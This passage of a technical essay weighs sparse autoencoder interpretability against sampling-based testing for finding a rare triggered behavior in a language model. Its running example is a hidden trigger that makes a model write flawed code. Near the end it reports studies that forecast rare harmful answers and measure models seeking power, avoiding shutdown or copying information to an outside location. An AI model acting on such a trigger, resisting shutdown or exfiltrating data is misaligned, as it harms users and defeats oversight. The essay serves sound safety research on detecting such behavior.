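Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries are in this regime, because they know neither exponent. Their experiments on $\beta$ gave mixed results. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000 latents without the loss leveling off. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if a feature's strength could vary, the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension. They think this case is more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

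They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbor, but few did. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a near-duplicate, but in the one the researchers examined more closely, the duplicates were dead. In Inception v1, an image model, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbors, though these may just be copies of one another.

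Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They ranked the Gemma Scope latents by activation frequency and found that frequency falls with rank at a slope of $-0.57$ in one dictionary and $-0.74$ in another. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, their definition makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, so the same measurements appear to give an $\alpha$ between about $-0.4$ and $-0.3$. Since $\beta$ is positive, that would put these dictionaries in the harmless regime if the frequencies of latents reflect the frequencies of features. They may not, because tiling would distort the latent frequencies.

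The floors measured on Claude don't show which regime applies either. The equations above imply that the floor falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the harmless regime and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the harmful one. On Claude it fell roughly as $N^{-1}$, so the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be near zero. That fits both a dictionary with little tiling and an $\alpha$ near zero and one with heavy tiling and a $\beta$ of 0.05. So a floor close to one over the number of alive latents is not evidence that the dictionary uses its latents well.

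### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also use latents for variations on a concept it already has. A latent for mathematics may break up into latents for algebra, geometry and so on, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general latent stops responding to particular cases because more specific latents respond to them instead. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because "short" has its own latent.

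They prove, for a pair of latents, that the usual sparsity rules favor both outcomes. Suppose a passage about algebra contains a general mathematics component of strength 3 and a perpendicular algebra component of strength 4. With two separate latents, the sparsity penalty is proportional to $3 + 4 = 7$. A single latent along the combined direction reconstructs the passage equally well and reduces the penalty to $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If the autoencoder instead keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, the combined latent takes up one place instead of two. Under either rule, training favors an algebra latent that includes the mathematics component, and the general latent stays inactive on algebra.

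This breaks the allocation model's assumption that each latent responds to only one feature. Jin and colleagues point out that it can also waste latents, because a dictionary that keeps dividing familiar concepts has less room for new ones. The eleven latents for San Francisco in the largest Claude dictionary may be an example.

Splitting may, however, give a rare concept that resembles a common one its own latent somewhat sooner than its frequency and strength would suggest. The obscure library is a special case of software libraries in general, so a latent for it could combine the two components and reduce the penalty as well as the reconstruction error.

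Absorption could make latents for rare concepts unreliable even when they exist. Jin and colleagues tested this on the 26 features for the first letter of a word in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. Rarer letters did not have more absorption. The ordinary correlation between frequency and absorption was $+0.30$, not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). The correlation between their ranks was $+0.40$ ($p = 0.041$), so if anything the more common letters had slightly more absorption. The features for the rare letters Q, J and X all had absorption rates below 0.1.

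This is mildly reassuring, but words beginning with Q are far more common than anything near the floor. The test also used concepts that the autoencoder had already learned to some degree, so it gives little evidence about whether a rare concept gets a latent at all.

Jin and colleagues propose an extra loss term that discourages two similar latents from sharing a concept. Over five training runs, it reduced the average absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.07 and preserved reconstruction quality. Their measurements do not show whether the dictionary used the freed latents to represent rarer concepts.

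### Whether the floor depends on the training method

A shortage of latents is probably not the whole explanation. The largest Claude dictionary had millions of unused latents and still lacked one for some of the London boroughs. In the allocation model, no latent should go unused, because a spare one can always represent the next most frequent feature. Unless Claude had no separate features for those boroughs, training had failed to find the best way to divide the latents among features.

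One reason a dictionary might skip a rare concept is that rare features are slow to learn. Training changes a latent's direction a little after each batch of text, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) shows that the average change due to a feature is proportional to how often the feature is present. If two latents are equally wrong but one belongs to a feature that is 1,000 times rarer, that latent's average correction is 1,000 times smaller.

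Most researchers train autoencoders with Adam, a method that rescales each weight's correction by the size of its recent corrections. According to the paper's analysis of a simplified case, Adam narrows the gap in speed, but the remaining difference is a factor of at least about the square root of the frequency ratio. A feature on one token in 100 is 120,000 times as frequent as one at the floor of the largest Claude dictionary, so the difference in speed between them would be a factor of at least about 350.

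The paper's own algorithm, BeFOND, divides out the effect of frequency, and under certain conditions it provably learns all features at the same rate. The main condition is that its running estimate of how often latents are active, alone and together, matches the frequencies in the current batch.

After 1,000 updates on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, BeFOND had an F1 score of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of the features. Two versions that used ordinary corrections for learning, for inference or for both scored lower even after 100,000 updates. By the end of training, BeFOND also did better on the rarest quarter than all the standard autoencoders in the comparison. So at least on this data, part of the difficulty with rare features comes from the training algorithm.

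But the dictionary in this test had 16,384 latents, one for every feature, so it did not have to leave out any feature. A faster algorithm reaches the best division of latents sooner but does not change which division has the lowest loss. With three latents and the five features in the example, even a perfect algorithm would leave out T.

The researchers also trained smaller BeFOND dictionaries, with 4,096 latents for the same 16,384 features. On a scale from 0 to 1, their directions matched the true ones with an average score of about 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the best standard autoencoder. We can't tell from this average whether the matched features were common or rare.

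Results on a real language model are encouraging, but they do not cover concepts as rare as the ones at issue here. On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND dictionaries kept improving as they grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the standard ones improved much less. But each BeFOND dictionary was trained on only 50 million tokens. The obscure library would appear 0.5 times on average in that much text, and no algorithm can learn a concept that is absent from its training data. BeFOND also needs more computation per token, because it finds the active latents in repeated steps instead of one.

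The best test of the allocation model would use artificial data and a dictionary with fewer latents than features, since researchers could check exactly which features are missing. *SynthSAEBench* recommends this setting, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders this way but assumed that they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. He used the other 12,288 as a control group, to check that a quality measure does not give credit for features the dictionary lacks.

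His results fit the assumption but don't prove it. For each autoencoder, he tested how well a few of its latents could detect particular features. When the features were among the 4,096 most frequent, autoencoders that matched the true directions better also tended to do better on this test, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.76. For the rarer features, the correlations were only between 0.01 and 0.23, as one would expect if none of the autoencoders had learned those features.

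The division is probably less clean than in the allocation model. In the original *SynthSAEBench* experiments, the best autoencoder had an average F1 score of only about 0.88 at its best setting, while simple classifiers trained on the correct answers for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.97. *SynthSAEBench* explains that when latents are scarce, training can reduce the reconstruction error by blending several features into one latent. A rare trigger might therefore appear in the dictionary as a minor part of a latent for something else. A researcher who looked at the passages that most activate this latent would mainly see the more common concept.

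The benchmark's standard settings cannot test the effect of strength, because average strength falls only from 5.0 to 4.0 as features get rarer. Ranking features by frequency therefore gives almost the same order as ranking them by frequency times squared strength. Users can change both the frequency and strength settings, so they could add a few rare but strong features and see whether these get latents before weaker, more common ones.

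The floor is best understood as a consequence of what training minimizes. A better algorithm can lower it by using idle latents and learning rare features faster, but changing the order in which features get latents requires a different loss or different text. Making a trigger 100 times as frequent in the training text raises $p_i s_i^2$ as much as making it ten times as strong, but the researcher can control only the frequency.

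## How many occurrences a dictionary needs

Working out how many times a dictionary must see a concept requires both the frequency floor and the amount of training text. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens occurs about 80 times in a billion tokens of training text and about 8,000 times in 100 billion. So the argument's second premise, that a concept at the floor has already occurred many times, depends on how much text the researchers used.

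### From frequency to occurrence count

Templeton and colleagues do not give the number of training tokens for their Claude dictionaries in their methods section, but they explain how they chose the number for the largest one. They tried many combinations of dictionary size and training length, found which gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and set the number of training steps accordingly. They used each token only once, so the amount of text was proportional to the number of steps.

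In research notes published a month earlier, Anthropic's researchers called 200,000 steps a reasonable default, with 2,048 or 4,096 tokens in each step. That gives a rough scale of 0.4 or 0.8 billion tokens. The largest Claude dictionary probably used more, since Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of steps rises with available compute. The table shows what different token budgets would mean if the floor is one over the number of alive latents, or 1 in 11.7 million tokens. The last column is for the obscure software library that appears once in 100 million tokens.

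| Training tokens | Occurrences at the floor | Mentions of the library |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion (default, smaller steps) | 35 | 4 |
| 0.8 billion (default, larger steps) | 70 | 8 |
| 1 billion | 85 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 850 | 100 |
| 40 billion (as for the GPT-4 dictionary) | 3,400 | 400 |

On any of these assumptions, a concept at the floor has occurred dozens of times or more, so the second premise holds. But an ideal behavioral test needs only one occurrence, so the count at the floor is also how many times as much text the dictionary needs, and it matters a great deal whether that is 50 or 5,000.

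Knowing that the researchers aimed for the lowest loss does not narrow down the count at the floor much. Anthropic's notes mention cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the size of the activations by less than 1%. If halving the number of latents doubles the floor frequency, the count at the floor would quadruple, because training is also twice as long, and the loss would barely change.

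These counts refer to mentions of a name. A feature may be active on several tokens per mention, so the number of tokens that help train the latent could be several times the count.

### Whether the number is fixed

Extrapolating to rarer concepts usually involves the assumption that every feature needs the same number of occurrences, however rare it is. There is a statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a latent for some feature would reduce the loss by $s^2$ each time the feature appears. If the feature has frequency $p$, it appears about $pT$ times in $T$ tokens, give or take $\sqrt{pT}$. The total saving on that text therefore has a relative error of about

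$$\frac{\sqrt{pT}}{pT} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{pT}}.$$

With 100 occurrences the error is about 10%, whether they are spread over a million tokens or a trillion, because the error depends only on the count. This assumes that training uses all the information in the text, which it may not.

The floors measured on Claude are not enough to determine whether a shortage of examples or a shortage of latents sets the floor. A shortage of examples would put it at $c/T$, where $c$ is the number of occurrences a feature needs, while a shortage of latents would put it near $1/N$. The measured floors were close to $1/N$, but this does not establish a shortage of latents, because $N$ here counts only the latents that were alive. Under Zipf's law, the number of concepts above any given frequency is inversely proportional to that frequency. If every concept above the floor gets one latent and the other latents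 die, the floor will be inversely proportional to the number of alive latents whatever the cause.

The count at the floor is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how many occurrences a concept needs. That many occurrences were enough about half the time. A concept that got no latent because all the latents went to more common concepts might have needed fewer.

Gao and colleagues measured a related quantity, the amount of text a dictionary needs before its reconstruction error stops falling. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, the number of tokens grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. If each feature needs a fixed number of occurrences and the floor falls as $1/n$, the number of tokens should grow in proportion to $n$. With an exponent of 0.65, however, a dictionary 1,000 times as large would converge on 89 times as much text, and concepts at its floor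 would have occurred about one-eleventh as many times during training as concepts at the smaller dictionary's floor.

Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero. The exponents are also imprecise, because the number of tokens to convergence depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights, and Gao and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced rates. In one set of runs, they needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate and the size of the dictionary.

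The loss can converge before the latents for rare features do, which is the main reason to doubt that these features need fewer occurrences in larger dictionaries. If a model has 12 million features of equal strength whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarer 6 million account for only about 4% of all feature occurrences. A dictionary that had learned none of them would already have made about 96% of the possible improvement in the loss. If frequencies fall faster with rank $i$, as $i^{-1.5}$, the rarer half accounts for less than 0.01% of occurrences.

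Larger dictionaries may need more occurrences per feature. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training converged fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. With 100 times as many latents, each correction would be 10 times smaller. If a latent then needs more corrections to reach the right direction, the amount of training text would have to grow faster than the dictionary.

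Their largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4, did not converge because they lacked the compute. If its floor were one over its number of alive latents, a concept at that frequency would have occurred about 2,600 times in the 40 billion training tokens.

Two details of Gao and colleagues' method could affect the library more than we would expect from its 400 mentions. One is a small constant in Adam, which divides each correction by the size of recent corrections plus this constant. Gao and colleagues averaged corrections over steps of 131,072 tokens, so a latent that activates on one token in a step receives a very small correction. If the constant were larger than that correction, Adam would no longer scale it up properly. They noticed that corrections could become this small and set the constant to less than a billionth.

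The other is the extra loss term that revives dead latents. It trains any latent that has not activated for about 10 million tokens to reduce the error left by the rest of the dictionary. A latent that activated only on the library would go 100 million tokens between mentions, on average, and would count as dead about 90% of the time. During that time, the extra term would keep training it to represent other things. The term has a small weight, typically 1/32, but it could act hundreds of times between two mentions. Gao and colleagues remark that one activation in 10 million tokens is therefore "in some sense the minimum density" for a latent, although the small weight may allow lower densities.

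### More text at the same frequencies

The most direct way to study the effect of the occurrence count is to change the amount of text while keeping the frequencies in it the same. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for four types of autoencoder and three language models. They ran ordinary web text through each model and kept a random 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activations, for training sets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about 50, 250, 500 and 5,000 times in these sets.

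They then checked how many latents in the smaller runs had a counterpart in the 500-million-token run. They compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing of the two dictionaries' latents with the highest total cosine, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were above 0.7.

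| Model and autoencoder | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The ReLU autoencoders, like those trained on Claude, use a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

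The share of matching latents rose with the amount of text in every case, while the loss had already leveled off. For example, Ghosh and colleagues tested how well Gemma predicted text when a BatchTopK autoencoder's reconstruction replaced its real activations. On a scale where 1 means no damage, one autoencoder scored 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 50 million and 0.987 after 500 million. We would expect this gap between loss and latents from the calculation with Zipf's law.

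Many of the unmatched latents were partly learned. In the Gemma BatchTopK run on 5 million tokens, the two pairings agreed on a partner for two-thirds of the latents, and the average decoder cosine was 0.45. But a partly learned latent can be misleading. In one ReLU pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent's description was about medical topics such as cancer, and the second's was about mathematical expressions and code.

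The BatchTopK autoencoders behind these results had 16,384 or 65,536 latents and kept an average of 80 or 160 active per token. Even with 65,536 latents and 80 active per token, the average latent would have activated about 6,000 times in 5 million tokens. Frequent latents pull this average up, so a typical latent activated less often. Still, a few dozen occurrences are probably too few for an autoencoder trained in the usual way.

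The table doesn't show how many occurrences are required, though, because Ghosh and colleagues report the share for all latents together and do not separate rare from common ones. They also compare each small run with a single large run. Two runs on the full 500 million tokens might not agree completely, so 29% could be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

It is also unclear whether the runs began from the same initial weights. The description of the experiment does not mention a random seed, but in two of the three example pairs, the latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent weights, since there were at least 16,384 possible numbers. If the runs did share their initial weights, the percentages probably overstate how well independent runs would agree.

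The number of training steps is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept it fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, which would give about 2,400 steps for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million. Their settings raise the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would end before the penalty reached full strength. But with the strongest penalty, the small ReLU runs ended up about as sparse as the large ones, which suggests that the penalty did reach full strength.

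If the number of steps did fall with the amount of text, the smaller runs had both fewer examples and fewer corrections. The two always change together when researchers go through the text only once, as Templeton and colleagues did. Going through it several times would separate them, because a latent would get more corrections from each mention of a rare concept without seeing new contexts. Gao and colleagues trained some of their comparison autoencoders for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens.

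### What more text cannot fix

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the text will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that both dictionaries minimize the same loss, that the loss on the sample approaches the loss on all possible text, and that training gets close to the best solution. It also assumes identifiability, meaning that only one set of features gives the lowest loss and every clearly different set does noticeably worse.

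The theorem describes what happens as the amount of text grows without limit, so it gives no occurrence count. Identifiability is also a demanding condition for rare features, because replacing the library's latent with a useless one raises the average loss by at most the library's frequency times its squared strength. The condition may still hold, but the difference is so small that it could take an enormous amount of text for the theorem's result to apply to this latent.

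Sometimes no amount of text is enough. If everyone who mentions the library also mentions the company that makes it, the two features always appear together in the activations, and a single latent can account for both. To separate them, the dictionary needs occurrences where one feature appears without the other.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with positive weights. They note that the same activations can usually be split into features in more than one way, and they define conditions under which the true features are identifiable. Under these assumptions, they prove that their algorithm recovers all the features by adjusting each latent's threshold during training to control how often the latent activates. They believe this is the first such guarantee for a method of training sparse autoencoders.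 The guarantee applies to a real language model only as far as the model's activations fit the assumptions.

Chance, as well as the number of occurrences, affects whether a concept gets a latent. Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained on the same data, so each concept occurred the same number of times in every run, yet most of what the autoencoders learned differed.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features that vary between runs contribute little to the reconstruction. These features also tend to lie in the same small regions of the activation space each time, as if different directions in each run represented the same thing. Rare features typically contribute little to the reconstruction, so they may be especially prone to this variation. An investigator might then find some trace of the library in every dictionary but a dedicated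 latent for it in only a few.

### An estimate from averaging

A simple calculation shows how few occurrences might be enough under good conditions. Suppose someone has labeled $k$ tokens on which a feature is present, and the dictionary has already removed what its other latents can explain. What remains on each token is the feature, with strength $s$ in the direction $\mathbf{u}$, plus everything else, $\mathbf{e}$:

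$$\mathbf{r}_j = s\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{e}_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, k.$$

Let the average squared length of $\mathbf{e}$ be $R$ times $s^2$. If the $\mathbf{e}_j$ are independent and average out to zero, the mean of the $k$ vectors is $s\,\mathbf{u}$ plus an error with a squared length of about $Rs^2/k$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this error is nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, so the cosine between the mean and the true direction is

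$$c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + R/k}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k \approx R\,\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}.$$

If the feature's squared strength is 1/20 of the remaining variance, so that $R = 20$, the mean reaches a cosine of 0.7 after about 19 occurrences and 0.9 after about 85. Weaker features need proportionally more:

| $R$ | Occurrences for a cosine of 0.7 | Occurrences for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
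| 20 | 19 | 85 |
| 100 | 96 | 430 |
| 300 | 290 | 1,280 |

The value of 20 is only an illustration. The last row is roughly what we would expect for a feature that is no stronger than the others on its token, when none of those others have been removed, since up to 300 latents were active on an average token in the Claude dictionaries. The number 85 appears both here and as the count at the Claude floor for a billion training tokens, but this is a coincidence, because the two figures rest on different assumptions.

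An autoencoder has a harder task because the tokens are unlabeled. It has to find what these few dozen tokens, out of billions, have in common, while other features compete for the same latent. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the difference is large, since most latents did not reach a cosine of 0.7 after an average of thousands of activations. That comparison is a little unfair, because the reference dictionary has errors too. If two dictionaries each have a cosine of 0.84 with the true direction and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is only about 0.7.

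Averaging also has problems that more occurrences do not fix. People mention the library when they ask for code, so the mean will contain much of "request for code" as well. Subtracting the mean of similar requests that do not mention the library would remove most of this. Averaging requires someone to label the mentions, and that person must already know the concept, so the method cannot replace a dictionary for finding an unknown trigger.

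### Occurrences needed to interpret a latent

Once a latent exists, researchers need examples of what activates it to tell what it stands for. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 examples for each latent from 2 million tokens and excluded any latent with fewer. To be included, a latent had to activate about once in 133,000 tokens, nearly 90 times the frequency of a concept at the floor of the largest Claude dictionary.

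In the Gemma Scope collection, the researchers' filters removed 51% of the latents in autoencoders with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. Some of these latents were common enough, but a second filter removed them because they often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the examples to about 20 tokens.

Finding 15 examples of the library would take 1.5 billion tokens on average, and a 95% chance of finding that many would require about 2.2 billion. Gao and colleagues used up to 32 activations per latent for one of their automatic methods, 16 to build an explanation and 16 to test it. Finding 32 for the library would take 3.2 billion tokens on average. This text can come from the dictionary's own dataset, where Templeton and colleagues got their examples. Training a dictionary on 40 billion tokens would already have covered about 400 mentions of the library.

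The examples are useful only if the latent responds to the concept reliably. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new passages similar to each latent's examples and checked whether the latent activated on them. Of 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. If a latent responds to only half of the mentions of its concept, collecting 15 examples takes twice as much text. Larger autoencoders did worse on average, which is a problem for rare concepts because they need large dictionaries. Among the latents that passed the filters, frequency made almost no difference, but the filters had already removed the rarest ones.

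A handful of examples can also suggest too broad an explanation. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A common automatic method would still give a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". They warn that such errors become more serious as latents become rarer and more specific. For the library, a researcher would want to check that the latent stays inactive when people mention similar libraries. Those examples should be easier to find, since many similar libraries will be better known.

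Measuring how often a latent misses its concept is harder, because the researcher has to find mentions without relying on the latent. Anthropic's researchers, who ran out of text for the Golden Gate Bridge, had Claude rate short snippets of real text. They didn't use invented passages because those might not cover all the ways a concept comes up in the right proportions. Their 20 million tokens would contain, on average, 1.7 mentions of a concept at the floor of the largest Claude dictionary and 0.2 mentions of the library. Claude would have to rate about 12 million snippets to collect 15 mentions of the library. Searching for the library's name would take much less work, but only someone who already suspected the library would know to search for it.

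## What it costs to see a rare behavior once

A behavioral test needs only one case in which a prompt mentions the obscure library, the model writes flawed code and the grader notices. The effort required is the number of prompts testers have to try before they can expect this to happen.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial reveals the behavior with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ trials all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, the chance of missing must fall to 5%:

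$$e^{-pn} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each trial, testers need about 3 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 4.6 million for a 99% chance. One million trials is the average wait, but it gives them only a 63% chance.

The same equation gives an upper bound on $p$ when testers see nothing. If $p$ were above $3/n$, then $n$ trials would have produced a sighting at least 95% of the time, so testers can reject such values with 95% confidence. A million trials without a sighting put $p$ below about 3 in a million, but don't show how far below. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when $p$ is much smaller than $1/n$, the observed frequency is almost always zero, so testers cannot use it to distinguish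 a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

A bound of 3 in a million may not be reassuring. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behavior at the bound would appear about 7,500 times a day.

### From tokens to prompts

For a behavior with a trigger, $p$ is a product of three rates:

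$$p = t \times e \times r,$$

where $t$ is the trigger rate per prompt, $e$ is the expression rate and $r$ is the recognition rate. The library's trigger rate is $10^{-8}$ per token of ordinary text. If a prompt is 500 tokens long and mentions the library at most once, the rate per prompt is 500 times as high, or 5 in a million. With an expression rate of 0.5 and a recognition rate of 0.8, $p$ is 2 in a million, and testers need 1.5 million prompts, or 750 million tokens.

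Each of these assumptions can change the cost a great deal:

| Assumptions | $p$ per prompt | Prompts for a 95% chance | Tokens in the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model always writes the flaw, grader always notices | 5 in a million | 600,000 | 300 million |
| $e = 0.5$, $r = 0.8$ | 2 in a million | 1.5 million | 750 million |
| The same, but mentions come five to a prompt | 0.4 in a million | 7.5 million | 3.75 billion |
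| $e = 0.01$, $r = 0.8$, one mention per prompt | 0.04 in a million | 75 million | 37.5 billion |

The third row shows why the number of mentions can be misleading. Mentions tend to come in bursts, and five in one prompt give the model only one chance to answer wrongly. The relevant count is the number of independent prompts that contain the trigger.

These figures leave out the answers, which the model has to write and the grader has to read. They also assume the grader never flags a sound answer. If it flagged one in 10,000, it would produce about 150 false alarms over 1.5 million prompts, compared with an average of three real sightings. Someone would then have to check every flagged answer to find the real ones.

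Testers could take several answers from each prompt. If the answers are independent, $m$ answers to a prompt that mentions the library reveal the flaw with probability $1-(1-er)^m$. For $er = 0.4$ and $m = 5$ this is 0.92, but five new prompts that mention the library would produce two sightings on average, so new prompts are a better use of a fixed number of answers. At very low expression rates the difference almost disappears, and repeated answers make sense if suitable prompts are scarce.

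### Prompts differ in how easily they elicit a behavior

Language models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce both good and bad answers. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the target behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to predict how a model will behave at a much larger scale than testers can try.

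Many prompts have elicitation probabilities that are small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests and had an automatic judge score the answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. But 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

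With so many answers, these results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to produce harm at least once. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Its errors could still account for some of the increase for the other models.

When prompts have different elicitation probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once, with one answer per prompt, is

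$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \approx 1 - e^{-(p_1 + \dots + p_n)}.$$

The approximation holds when the individual probabilities are small. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once reaches 95% when those probabilities add up to 3, so 300,000 prompts are enough if each has a 1 in 100,000 probability of eliciting it. Jones and colleagues call the overall chance the aggregate risk, and found that it can be high even when no single prompt elicits the behavior often.

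### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict failures that do not appear in a small test. They estimated the elicitation probability of every test prompt and studied how the largest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among $n$ prompts.

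They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores grow along a straight line as $\log n$ increases. This is equivalent to a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-d}.$$

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of $n$. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, which gives probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017.

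The researchers tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model and much less compute than sampling answers. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

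Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the settings for the worst request, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02, because many of the true probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

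The probability of one exact answer is a poor estimate of the chance of any harmful answer, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full answers to 10,000 requests. The average error in that experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 75% of the time.

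The remaining behaviors were seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying important information to an outside location. Jones and colleagues tested these with multiple-choice questions and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecasts of the worst case had an average absolute error of 0.05. In the case that matters most, when no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, the error was 0.14, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 0.18. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what it does in practice.

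In these experiments, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues think the same line could extend to billions of queries, but checking this would be prohibitively expensive. They also assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If users change how they write after a model's release, or attackers adapt to its refusals, the forecast may no longer apply.

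Discrete triggers pose a further problem because the method extrapolates from the prompts that happened to be in the test. A sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.5% chance of including the library. The ten highest scores would therefore almost certainly come from prompts without it, and would reflect how often the model writes flawed code for other reasons. A line fitted to those scores can't predict a jump to 0.5 when the library appears. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. The method is best suited to behaviors that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, such as giving out forbidden information as requests become more persuasive.

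### Searching for rare inputs

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their trials at random. If they have evidence about where failures are more likely, they can use fewer trials. In importance sampling, researchers draw from a distribution $q$ in which the behavior is more common than in the original distribution $p$, then weight each sighting by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for the difference. Suppose testers write prompts so that half mention the library, when naturally only 5 in a million would. Each sighting then gets a weight of one hundred-thousandth. A handful of prompts would probably reveal the flaw, and a few hundred would measure its frequency well.

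These testers already suspect the library. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied what researchers can do when they know the unwanted output but not the input that produces it. They call the task low-probability estimation. Their models had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The behavior occurred when one particular token was the model's top choice for the next token.

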